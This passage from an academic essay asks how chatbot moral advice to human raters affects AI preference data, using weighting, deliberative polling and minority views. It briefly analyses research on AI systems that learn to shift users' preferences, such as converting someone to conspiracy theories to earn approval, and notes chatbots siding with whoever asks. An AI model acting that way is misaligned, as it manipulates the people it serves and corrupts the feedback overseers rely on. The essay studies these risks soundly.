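If neither surveillance nor scoring detects absorbed advice, a developer could restrict hiring to people who have never taken moral advice from AI. Such people would be scarce on the usual platforms. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 72% of 1,035 Prolific participants said they used AI frequently or daily.

People who don't use AI may still be exposed to it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, warns that search engines and online articles can expose participants in a "no AI" control group to AI output. The pilot study *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) found that results in its "no AI" group varied with participants' earlier habits, and suggests sorting participants by how much AI they normally use. That seems more realistic than looking for people who have never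 been exposed to AI.

Sorting raters by exposure relies on self-reports, and raters may not know whether AI advice shaped their views. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped raters' recorded preferences between two texts, and the raters didn't notice 91% of the swaps. Missing a swap isn't the same as forgetting where an opinion came from, but it gives some reason to doubt what raters report about their own judgments. Raters may also have a reason to lie. If unexposed raters are scarce and a company pays extra for them, more people will claim to be unexposed.

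The main objection to the first position is that real non-users, even if the developer can find them, are a biased sample too. Veselovsky and colleagues found that younger crowdworkers were more likely to use AI, so a pool without users would probably be older. Non-users also differ in ways less visible than age. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a small survey of programmers who use AI, left out non-users and cautions that they "differ markedly" from users.

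People's reasons for not using a chatbot may be closely tied to their moral views. A person who takes a family quarrel to her sister or her priest instead of a chatbot may well have stricter views about what relatives owe each other. Matching non-users to the public by age and education won't remove that difference, just as similar adjustments did not correct the large vaccine surveys.

In the running example, non-users put the apology at 20%, while today's public is at 15%. Excluding every exposed rater therefore changes the error from −4 points to +5. A defender of the first position can answer that the target is the public in a world without chatbots, for which 20% is the right figure. But if users and non-users differed just as much before chatbots, the non-users are five points off on either target.

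### Weighting by exposure

A less drastic remedy is to keep all the raters and weight their ratings. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* calculates a group's weight by dividing its share of the population by its share of the pool. In the paper's simulation, one kind of rater makes up two thirds of the pool but half of the population, so its weight is 0.75, while the other kind's is 1.5.

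The same calculation works for exposure. With 90% of raters and 50% of the public exposed, each exposed rater gets a weight of about 0.56 and each unexposed rater a weight of 5. The weighted share who favor an apology is 15%, which matches today's public. The table compares this estimate with the alternatives. Its last two columns give each estimate's error relative to a public that never had chatbots. The first of these applies if advice caused the whole difference between users and non-users, and the second applies if the difference existed before the advice.

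| Treatment of the pool | Estimate | Error, today's public | Error, no chatbots: advice caused the gap | Error, no chatbots: gap came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as it is | 11% | −4 | −9 | −4 |
| Exclude exposed raters | 20% | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Weight by exposure | 15% | 0 | −5 | 0 |

Weighting thus corrects the sampling bias, provided that exposed raters resemble exposed members of the public. It does not make the result independent of AI advice, because the weighted figure still includes any change the advice has made to the public's moral views.

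Weighting also reduces precision. A hundred of the 1,000 raters now carry half the total weight, so the sample gives about as much information as 360 equally weighted raters. Eckman and colleagues note that machine learning researchers typically don't correct for unrepresentative pools, partly because each item gets only about three ratings. If 10% of raters are unexposed, 73% of items with three random raters will have no unexposed rater to weight up. The developer would then have to use a statistical model to estimate each group's views from many items together, and weight the estimates by each group's share of the population.

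Adjusting for chatbot use has some precedent. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots, repeated its analyses with participants' self-reported AI use included, and no effect of the experimental conditions gained or lost significance at the 5% level. This result is less reassuring for rater pools, because an experiment compares groups that can contain similar numbers of heavy users, which cancels out much of their influence. A rater pool's average involves no such comparison, so their influence remains in it.

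### Labels from before chatbots

Using ratings collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoids the problem of finding people who haven't asked it for moral advice. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* used answers from three earlier studies as a human baseline and found that AI-generated answers were more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. A developer could similarly give today's raters moral dilemmas that people judged in, say, 2021, and compare the two sets of judgments.

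If 20% favored an apology then and 11% do now, AI advice is only one possible explanation. Attitudes to family and work may have changed for other reasons, and the two pools may have included different kinds of people. The old pool may not have been representative either. Eckman and colleagues describe crowdworkers as younger, more educated and poorer than the population.

Old labels are therefore more useful as a comparison than as a replacement for new ones. They also cover only the questions that people asked at the time. Nobody in 2021 rated a 2026 model's answers to the cashier, so a developer who needs those ratings has to get them from people who live with chatbots now.

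## Second position: exposed raters represent a society that has changed

In the running example, half the public has taken AI advice, and support for an apology has fallen from 20% to 15%. People who hold the second position accept the 15% figure. They argue that it is what adults think today, which is what a survey of moral views should report.

Opinion research has always included people whose moral views were shaped by others. Priests preach about divorce, teachers show children what counts as fair, and editors choose which wrongs their readers hear about. Pollsters still count churchgoers, and nobody expects a poll to estimate what the country would think of divorce if it had never heard a sermon. If a woman asked a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister, found the answer convincing and still agrees with it a year later, her view seems to be as much her own as if she had got it from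 her priest.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about raters, so it has to be reconstructed, mostly from research on technology and moral change and from an old dispute among economists about advertising.

### Technology has changed moral views before

Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, describe six ways technology alters moral beliefs. One is by adding options. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, which preserved the organs. Doctors then had to ask whether it was acceptable to keep someone on a ventilator for organ donation. Most ethicists decided it was, preferably with prior consent, and people came to understand death differently. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, stresses the role of the new concept of brain death.

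Technology can also reduce the bad consequences of an act. Cheap, effective contraception largely removed the taboo on sex outside marriage. Some unmarried couples had children anyway, and as unmarried parents became more common, the stigma on them weakened too.

A survey about organ donation today therefore reaches people whose idea of death was partly shaped by the ventilator, and nobody proposes to correct for that. Danaher and Sætra say they are describing social morality, meaning what people believe about right and wrong, and not whether those beliefs have become truer. Pollsters also aim only to describe what people believe.

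The comparison with ventilators is limited because a ventilator only changes what people can do, and they still work out the ethics for themselves. A chatbot will give them a verdict on the cashier. Churches and advice columns also give verdicts, so they are a closer precedent.

### Why not keep the target at 2022?

To avoid AI influence, a developer could define the target population as of a date before chatbots. But nobody now under 22 was an adult when ChatGPT came out, so the youngest adults would have no say. Everyone else would get a model trained on opinions they may no longer hold. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes alignment methods for assuming that values are fixed, when they change with generations and circumstances.

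*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what can go wrong when an AI system's actions can change a person's state of mind. The standard mathematical model of an AI system's choices scores every action with one fixed function, R. The paper replaces R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind. The developer must then decide which state of mind to use for scoring. A system that maximizes the sum of R_θ₀ always scores actions by the person's initial state of mind, θ₀, even after the person has changed.

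Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. If Bob already believes them when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him. If he later stops believing them, the system will try to persuade him again, because only his original preferences count. They call this reward lock-in. A society has the same problem if its moral views in 2022 were mistaken.

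Those views were not free of outside influence either. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites research that traces differences in values to events whose institutional causes vanished long ago. But the paper supports the second position only in part, because it goes on to argue that AI that follows people's current preferences helps keep bad institutions in place.

The first position has a subtler target, the views people would hold today without chatbots. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar idea, scoring actions by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI system. They object that this gives up any improvement the system could bring. If a chatbot pointed out something a rater had overlooked about the supervisor's side, the developer would have to discount what she learned.

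### The pool still has to match the public

Developers may still need to adjust their rater pools under the second position. AI advice has reached more of the raters than of the public, so the pool's figure is 11% while the public's is 15%. Someone who wants to describe society as it is should weight the raters to close that gap. The second position rules out only subtracting AI's influence on the public.

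The public may reach 11% in time, and a defender might reply that exposed raters are merely ahead of everyone else. Their answers would then be a forecast, which is a different estimand from the public's current views. The forecast may also be wrong, because people who start using chatbots later may not respond to them in the same way.

### When the adviser also takes the survey

The first position's complaint about circularity is harder to answer, because weighting the pool to match the public doesn't remove it.

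Economists argued about a similar circularity decades ago. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, denied that companies could justify producing more goods by pointing to wants they had created through advertising. He did not object to satisfying wants that came from elsewhere. If demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts every morning, there would be good reason to find him shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, he might do better with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith also imagined a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor keeps the wards full by knocking down pedestrians with his car.

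*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that expressed preferences alone can't distinguish an AI system that respects people's choices from one that wins their approval by shaping what they want.

The survey can be accurate even if this objection is correct. The pedestrians in Galbraith's town really are injured and need beds, and a count of them would be accurate, but the full wards don't prove that the doctor serves the town well. Similarly, 15% can be the right figure for the public without proving that the chatbots' advice is right.

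Training, however, uses the figure as a target. For example, suppose this time that Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories, and that the system maximizes the sum of R_θₜ, his opinion at each moment *t*. He scores the first one he sees −100, but seeing it converts him, so he scores each later one +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

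Asking Bob again later would not reveal the problem, because by then he has been converted and approves. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that retraining on fresh preferences is always enough. Hiring new raters every year has the same weakness if they have had the same advice.

The example is deliberately extreme. Training a chatbot on comparisons of single answers gives it little chance to plan how to persuade people over time, and Carroll and colleagues find that shorter planning horizons remove some incentives to influence people, though not all. But the circle doesn't require a plan. If chatbots lean toward the cashier by accident and their users come to agree, the next round of ratings will reward the same lean.

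### One adviser or many

Galbraith's best-known critic, Hayek (1961), argued in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* that Galbraith had proved far too much. He pointed out that nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any. His own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him, but he thought it absurd to conclude that it was therefore unimportant. He said the same of opinions and beliefs, which people also take largely from the culture around them.

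That is close to the second position, but Hayek added a condition. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this impossible because every producer competes with others, and because even a consumer under pressure from only one producer would soon feel the stronger influence of other people's example.

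Chatbots could weaken both of Hayek's safeguards. Sourati and colleagues note that a few companies provide most of the widely used models, which can offer the same suggestions to millions of people. They argue that members' different experiences produce some variety even in a small, insular community, but that a system everyone shares may prevent it. If the cashier's neighbors have all asked similar chatbots, their example will reinforce the advice instead of offsetting it.

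The more alike chatbots are, the more they shift public opinion as a whole, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose everyone consults one of nine chatbots with equal audiences, and each chatbot moves its users' support for an apology by ten points, up or down at random. If the directions are independent, the shifts partly cancel and overall public support typically moves by 10/√9, or about 3.3 points. If the nine are so alike that they amount to two independent advisers, as the panel of nine AI judges did, it typically moves by 10/√2, or about 7 points, compared with the full ten if there is only one adviser.

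Still, concentrated influence is not new. In the 1960s Americans had three main television networks, and many Europeans had a single state broadcaster. Pollsters rightly counted viewers' opinions, since the viewers did hold them. The 15% can therefore still describe the public when people have few advisers, though public approval becomes a weaker check on those advisers because fewer people have formed their standards anywhere else.

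### When does a changed view keep its authority?

Philosophers have long debated preferences that people acquire in suspect ways. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, usually takes the preferences as given. According to Elster (1986), it also assumes that the available options don't influence those preferences. Elster's counterexample is Aesop's fox, which decides that the grapes are sour because it can't reach them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, and doubts that such preferences should guide social choices.

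A survey can record adaptive preferences accurately and still mislead the people who act on it. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Nussbaum recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5% of the widows called it "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6% of the widowers, although widows tended to be especially deprived of health care and food. A government that used these answers to decide where to send doctors would have neglected the widows.

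AI advice fits this pattern only loosely. The fox stops wanting what it can't have, and Elster treats deliberate manipulation by others as a different problem. The nearest parallel is perhaps a rater who has only seen chatbots side with the cashier and no longer thinks of an apology as a possible answer.

Nussbaum also describes a change in the opposite direction. In a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, she met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government program tried to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker, and they would not have chosen to go back. An outside body had deliberately changed their views, yet the later views surely deserve more weight. A developer who fixed the target at a date before the program would have recorded that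 the women were content without clean water.

So a view doesn't lose its authority merely because somebody else caused it. Some adaptation is even healthy. Children stop wanting to fly like birds, and Nussbaum gave up her childhood wish to be the world's best opera singer. She argues that we need an account of the central goods people have a right to if we are to separate these cases from the widows'. Such an account works well for clean water but much less well for the cashier, because whether she owes an apology to her supervisor, who is also her sister, is not a matter of basic entitlement. To decide which raters' views count on questions like that, the developer would have to adopt a contested moral theory, which it was using the ratings to avoid.

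In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they lacked autonomy. They are often making reasonable choices among poor options, and she would instead ask whether a preference helps them flourish. Her objection also has some force against the first position, because dismissing a rater's opinion as the chatbot's implies that the rater couldn't assess the advice for herself.

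### Endorsement on reflection

Defenders of the second position can try to do without a moral theory by leaving the question to the rater. On an influential account of autonomy, which stems from the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a preference is a person's own if she accepts it when she reflects on it. In the simplest form of this account, it doesn't matter where the preference came from, so a rater's verdict on the cashier is hers if she thinks it over and stands by it, no matter who suggested it.

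But she must reflect with standards she already has. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. On reflection she sides with obedience, but her upbringing produced that attitude too. Likewise, a rater who learned from chatbots what makes a reprimand fair will use that standard to judge what chatbots told her about this one.

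The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who also defined autonomy in terms of reflection, recognized that influences such as hypnosis and manipulation can subvert that reflection. He held that autonomy requires reflection free of such influences, but could give no general account of which influences count. Colburn proposes that covert influences do, meaning those that explain a person's view only as long as she is unaware of them. If a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, the audience may leave wanting ice cream and praising its flavor. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find another reason to want it or regard the desire as an intrusion.

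This test is more useful for AI advice than origin alone. Suppose a rater says she changed her mind because a chatbot reminded her about the spoken warning. She can know what caused the change and still give it as her reason, so the influence was not covert. Forgetting where she picked up the point wouldn't matter. But if she moved toward the cashier's side because the chatbot kept flattering her, she probably couldn't give that as her reason and keep the view. How long a change lasts is a poor substitute for this test. According to Nussbaum, Elster expects preferences that come from learning to be hard to reverse, but in the persuasion experiment described earlier, the effect of a hidden influence had grown two weeks later.

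Ordinary ratings contain almost none of the information that Colburn's test requires. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study that didn't involve AI advice. They asked people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Many also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over time. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers, or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case the later ones are better.

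The recorded choices fit both explanations. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to collect people's reasons along with their choices. Collecting reasons would help with the cashier too, although a rater can get her reasons from a chatbot as easily as her verdict.

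## Third position: ratings should capture considered judgment

People who hold the third position think a developer should estimate the share of adults who would say the cashier owes her sister an apology after learning the store's rules, hearing the best case for each sister and talking it over with people who disagreed. In the running example, 20% of people without AI exposure, 15% of the public and 11% of the raters think she owes one. None of these figures measures considered judgment, because all three count people's answers whether or not they have thought about the question.

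### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised a way to estimate such shares in 1988. Most people have little reason to study public questions, since one opinion among millions will hardly affect what happens. Ordinary polls therefore pick up a lot of impressions from headlines. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains that a deliberative poll begins by surveying a random sample. The same people then meet for a weekend. They receive balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and question competing experts. At the end they answer the original questions again.

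By then the participants no longer resemble the public, because the public hasn't gone through the same weekend. This is intended, since their second answers are supposed to show what everyone else would think under the same conditions. The sample still has to be representative at the start, so the third position doesn't remove the sampling problem. If 90% of the participants had taken AI advice, compared with half the public, that difference might still affect their second answers.

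*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019 to discuss 47 policy proposals. One proposal was to let fewer refugees resettle in the US. Republican support for it fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending, and their answers barely changed, so the news that month is unlikely to explain the shifts. The parties didn't converge on everything. On a Green New Deal, the gap between their average ratings went from 4.6 to 5.0 on a 0 to 10 scale, though that change was not statistically significant.

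A 2007 poll in Sofia, Bulgaria, came closer to a moral question. Before deliberating, 43% of participants agreed that the Roma should live in separate neighborhoods. Afterwards 21% did, even though the share who thought Roma neighborhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60% to 69%. The two sets of answers would give a developer very different pictures of local views on segregation.

It isn't clear how long considered views last. Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* reports that in 2020 the Dallas participants voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they held after deliberating. PolicyEd's teaching materials on the same event (2022) include a question about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views." A return to old views wouldn't refute the third position, since the participants had gone back to ordinary conditions. But it would mean that people will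 often disagree with the answers of a model trained on considered judgments, including some people who helped produce those judgments.

### Do raters have a view to sample?

One argument for considered judgment is that an ordinary rating may not record a view at all. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish raters who have a real preference from those who misunderstood the task, had no opinion, or formed one on the spot.

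Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from one dataset in which a rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to raters having no opinion, including every case where the content was as bland as that greeting. When the content involved values, raters had mostly formed an opinion on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. This second problem, in which raters have relevant thoughts but haven't settled how to weigh them, is presumably more common in moral ratings. Deliberative polls are meant to help people do that weighing.

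The finding that verdicts on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts comes from a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues took the prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected for random prompts she rated

A value near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across an arbitrary set of prompts. They then split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five at a time, and recorded whether the majority scored each prompt above 50 out of 100. Leaving out the less consistent half flipped the majority on some prompts. That half also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so the inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out.

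The result is weaker evidence of missing opinions than it looks. A rater who finds one privacy request innocent and another dangerous will get a high inconsistency score just for distinguishing between them. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when only the more consistent half of raters judged, but 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did, so some verdicts were close enough to change with almost any change of raters. A more direct test used pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, and most of these judgments were fairly stable. Raters scored the two prompts within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

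Dropping inconsistent raters would not give a developer considered judgment. If a third of the public has no settled view on the cashier case, a pool that excludes them misrepresents the public. A deliberative poll includes these people and gives them a chance to form a view.

In the experiment where raters missed 91% of secret swaps, Wu had 50 people each pick the better answer in 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these choices, Wu immediately showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. When Wu swapped in the rejected answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

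These were short, unfamiliar texts, and raters couldn't see the two side by side when they explained their choices. Some explanations fitted the original choice better than the swapped one, which suggests that those raters partly remembered what they had chosen. Moral convictions should be harder to swap without people noticing, but perhaps not by much. Wu cites an earlier experiment on moral attitudes in which 67% of swaps went unnoticed. Wu's suggested remedies include asking raters to state their criteria before they choose, which is a small step toward deliberation.

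### AI advice as a condition of reflection

For someone who wants considered judgments, AI advice is one of the conditions under which people form their views, rather than contamination or just another cause of social change. Like a briefing or a conversation with a neighbor, it can be good or bad.

Suppose 12% of participants in a deliberative poll about the cashier ended up favoring an apology. Chatbots would then have moved the public more than halfway to its considered view by taking it from 20% to 15%. The rater pool, at 11%, would be even closer to that view, although it misrepresents what the public thinks today. If the poll ended at 25% instead, the advice would have led people away from their considered view, and the raters would be furthest from it.

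Nobody seems to have held such a poll on family quarrels, but Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) made this kind of comparison for policy in *DeliberationBench*. They took 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behavior. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views before and after a conversation with one of six AI models. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, while the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

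The proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. The travel group showed no such pattern, so the shifts seem to come from discussing the issues and not just from using a chatbot. The six models had similar effects. That is reassuring if the shared direction is good, but it also means people who consult different chatbots are not getting very independent advice.

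However, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans did not clearly change after the chatbot conversations, whereas it shrank by 0.31 points on a scale of 0 to 10 in the deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. If chatbots do the same with family quarrels, someone who has been in the cashier's place and someone who has been in the supervisor's may both become more certain of their views. The average could then move in the right direction even though neither had considered the other side.

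So a match in the average is only a first check. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to match the average, because a chatbot could produce the same shift by quite different means. A mismatch can also mislead, since a chatbot might do worse in the comparison for mentioning a fact that the poll's briefing left out.

### What ordinary chatbot advice lacks

The obvious objection is that most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel are not deliberating in Fishkin's sense. Fishkin and colleagues explain that the setting matters because people can reason either to defend their existing beliefs or to be accurate, and they are more inclined to aim for accuracy when they expect to justify their judgments. Discussion also tends to push people toward extremes when most of the arguments they hear favor the same side.

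A deliberative poll is designed to counter both tendencies. Experts with opposing views check the briefing materials, and organizers assign participants to groups at random, so most people meet someone who disagrees with them. Moderators are not allowed to hint at their own opinions. In Dallas, over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Participants give their final answers in confidence, so they don't need to please anyone.

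By contrast, when the cashier asks a chatbot late at night whether she did anything wrong, it gets only her side of the story. Nobody has checked its answer for balance, she won't have to defend her conclusion to her sister, and she may not know that the chatbot tends to side with whoever is asking. Her change of mind isn't evidence that she weighed an argument, because people follow a chatbot's moral advice whether or not it comes with reasons.

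Fishkin and colleagues describe everyday political talk as mostly conversation among people who already agree. If her alternative to the chatbot is a friend who always takes her side, a chatbot that mentions the supervisor's point of view even once may be an improvement. That is a fair defense of the chatbot as an adviser, but it doesn't make her answer a considered judgment. A developer can't tell from a rater's chatbot use whether she has thought more or less carefully than others.

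It is also unclear which conditions matter most. When earlier deliberative polls tested information separately from discussion, information alone changed few opinions, which suggests that giving raters a balanced fact sheet won't be enough. Studies usually combine the other conditions, so their separate effects are hard to identify. Much of the evidence that judgment improves, rather than just changes, is that participants know more afterwards. That evidence is useful if the question is what the store's protocol requires, but nobody has a comparable test for whether people have become wiser about what sisters owe each other.

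### Building the conditions in

Defenders of AI advice can reply that developers could supply the missing conditions. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). In a typical session, five people privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafts possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions in a simulated election to narrow down the drafts. The members then vote on the finalists and write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to revise the statement.

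Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The sessions also changed participants' opinions, leaving groups less evenly split. The gap between the two sides' shares of a group grew by about eight percentage points on average (a four-to-one split is a gap of 60 points). It did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions.

Minority opinions gained weight in the group statements, but members tended to move toward the majority. On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. Tessler and colleagues placed each text on a line from agreement to disagreement and estimated how much the minority's opinions had contributed to the group statement. Their weight was 0.29 in the first version, exactly proportional to the minority's size, and 0.36 after the criticisms. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%,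 and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. A developer who trained a model on the statements would therefore give dissenters slightly more than their share, while one who surveyed the members again would find fewer dissenters than before.

How much weight the minority gets is partly a design choice. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* points out that the designers can change how the system counts the predicted rankings, and that an earlier version tried rules ranging from weighting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. The essay also warns that the system may misjudge what people want if they don't write in standard English, a problem that no counting rule fully corrects.

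The Habermas Machine shows participants opposing views but doesn't give them a balanced briefing. It doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. Participants also never talk to one another, whereas *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Stanford's online platform is closer to a deliberative poll because its participants do talk to one another. According to *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, it runs video discussions in groups of eight to ten, manages the speaking order, prompts people who haven't spoken and takes the group through the arguments on each side.

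Some safeguards conflict with each other. *Who Does What?* describes a system that lets a dissenter confide in a chatbot, which then presents the opinion to the group as its own. This protects her from social pressure, but the others don't know who is influencing them. The same review cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate did little to help groups use AI assistance appropriately.

AI companies already collect considered judgments about some questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll, conducted with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and others, in which 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents. Participants were cautious about agents that handle medical or financial matters but more open to them if, for example, users had to approve an action before the agent completed it.

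This works for general rules, but it would be slow for individual ratings. At the Dallas rate of 47 proposals a weekend, Russo and colleagues' 1,618 family and workplace dilemmas would take about 34 weekends. With the Habermas Machine, which takes about 15 minutes per question, one group of five would need roughly 400 hours. A developer could more realistically have people deliberate about a few dozen dilemmas and check ordinary ratings against the results.

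The developer would also have to specify which conditions count as good. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no choice of what goes into a briefing is neutral. They add that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal traditions and may not suit people with other ideas about how to reach a sound view. Two reasonable briefings about the cashier, one by a labor lawyer and one by a family therapist, could produce two different considered shares. The estimand is then the share who would favor an apology after a particular process, and anyone who rejects that process has little reason to accept the number.

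Deliberation also makes raters less independent. If answers within groups of 13 had a correlation of 0.05, the 526 people in Dallas would provide about as much information as 329 independent people. More groups would still add information, because each has its own moderator and mix of people. But if the same AI system mediated every group, adding groups would not average out any bias the system had.

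Tessler and colleagues looked for such a lean in a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. On several of its nine questions, the groups' opinions moved in the same direction. For instance, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Groups whose statements leaned further toward one side were not clearly more likely to move that way, which counts against the system having steered them. But every group used the same system, so the comparison could not detect an influence that affected them all equally.

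## Fourth position: minority positions must be kept whatever their share

Suppose 3% of adults think the parents behaved worst in the cashier's story, because they took one daughter's side without hearing the other's. A developer recruits a rater pool that matches the public exactly, so 3% of the raters think so too. Three raters judge each case, and the developer keeps the majority verdict. The 3% view becomes the verdict only if at least two of the three raters hold it, which happens about once in 380 draws. The view therefore almost disappears from the data, even though the pool has no sampling bias.

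People who hold the fourth position think other things matter more in moral ratings than how many raters hold each view. The 3% may be right. They may know the problem best, perhaps from growing up as the daughter nobody asked. Or they may be mostly wrong but have noticed something the majority will need later.

### Mill's argument

John Stuart Mill made the classic defense of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that if everyone in the world but one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than that person would have to silence them. The numbers don't matter because silencing an opinion mainly harms everyone else, including later generations. They lose the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is right, or the clearer understanding that comes from arguing against it if it is wrong.

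Mill's first reason is that people are fallible. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered wiser and more just than almost anyone of his time. Marcus still persecuted Christians, because he sincerely thought they would break society apart. One objection is that governments have to act on beliefs that may be false, or they could never levy a tax. Mill answered that we can reasonably act on an opinion when others have had every chance to refute it and have failed. Since our confidence in the opinion depends on people being free to challenge it, that confidence can't justify silencing them.

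Mill thought it more common, though, for each side to have part of the truth. In his view, Rousseau was further from the truth overall than the admirers of civilization he attacked, but he was right about what they had missed. In lasting disputes, such as liberty against discipline, Mill would give extra encouragement to whichever side was in the minority at the time, because it stands for the "neglected interests."

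Even when an opinion is entirely true, people forget the reasons for it if nobody contests it, and eventually they forget what it means. Mill wanted people to hear objections from someone who believed them, because he didn't think a teacher's summary was enough. That is a hard standard for a chatbot to meet. But Mill didn't value disagreement for its own sake, and he expected more and more questions to be settled as humanity improved.

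Mill was writing about laws and social pressure, whereas a developer who averages ratings doesn't stop anyone from speaking. His argument therefore applies to raters only to the extent that people come to hear moral views through chatbots. If they do, his warning about the "quiet suppression" of half the truth fits well, because users can't see which views averaging has removed.

### From 4% to 94%

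In 1958, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and White people. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), the figure was still 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalized such marriages nationwide, and it passed 50% in 1997. If a developer in 1958 had asked three random adults and kept the majority verdict, approval would have won about once in 200 tries. Interracial couples who consulted a model trained on those verdicts would have read that their marriage was wrong.

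The national figure also did not show the views of many of the people most affected. In 1968, 56% of non-White adults approved, compared with 17% of White adults.

Gallup's *Record-High 86% Approve of Black-White Marriages* reports that approval rose by at least 30 points within each age cohort between 1991 and 2011, so most of the increase probably came from people changing their minds rather than from younger people replacing older ones. That fits Mill's idea that a minority can correct a majority, although the polls don't show what persuaded anyone.

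A case chosen with hindsight can't show that rare views are usually right. Plenty of other views must have had 4% support in 1958 and deserved no more. But nobody could have told from the percentage alone that this view was different.

### Three ways to lose a position

The simplest way to lose a minority position is to have no raters who hold it. A pool of 100 random raters has about a 5% chance of missing a position held by 3% of the population. If AI advice had cut the position's share among potential raters to 1%, the chance would be 37%. Weighting can't fix this, because there are no ratings to weight. Screening can make it worse by removing outlying raters. Coyne gives such removal as one cause of "majoritarian collapse", the failure to take minority preferences into account when ethics requires it.

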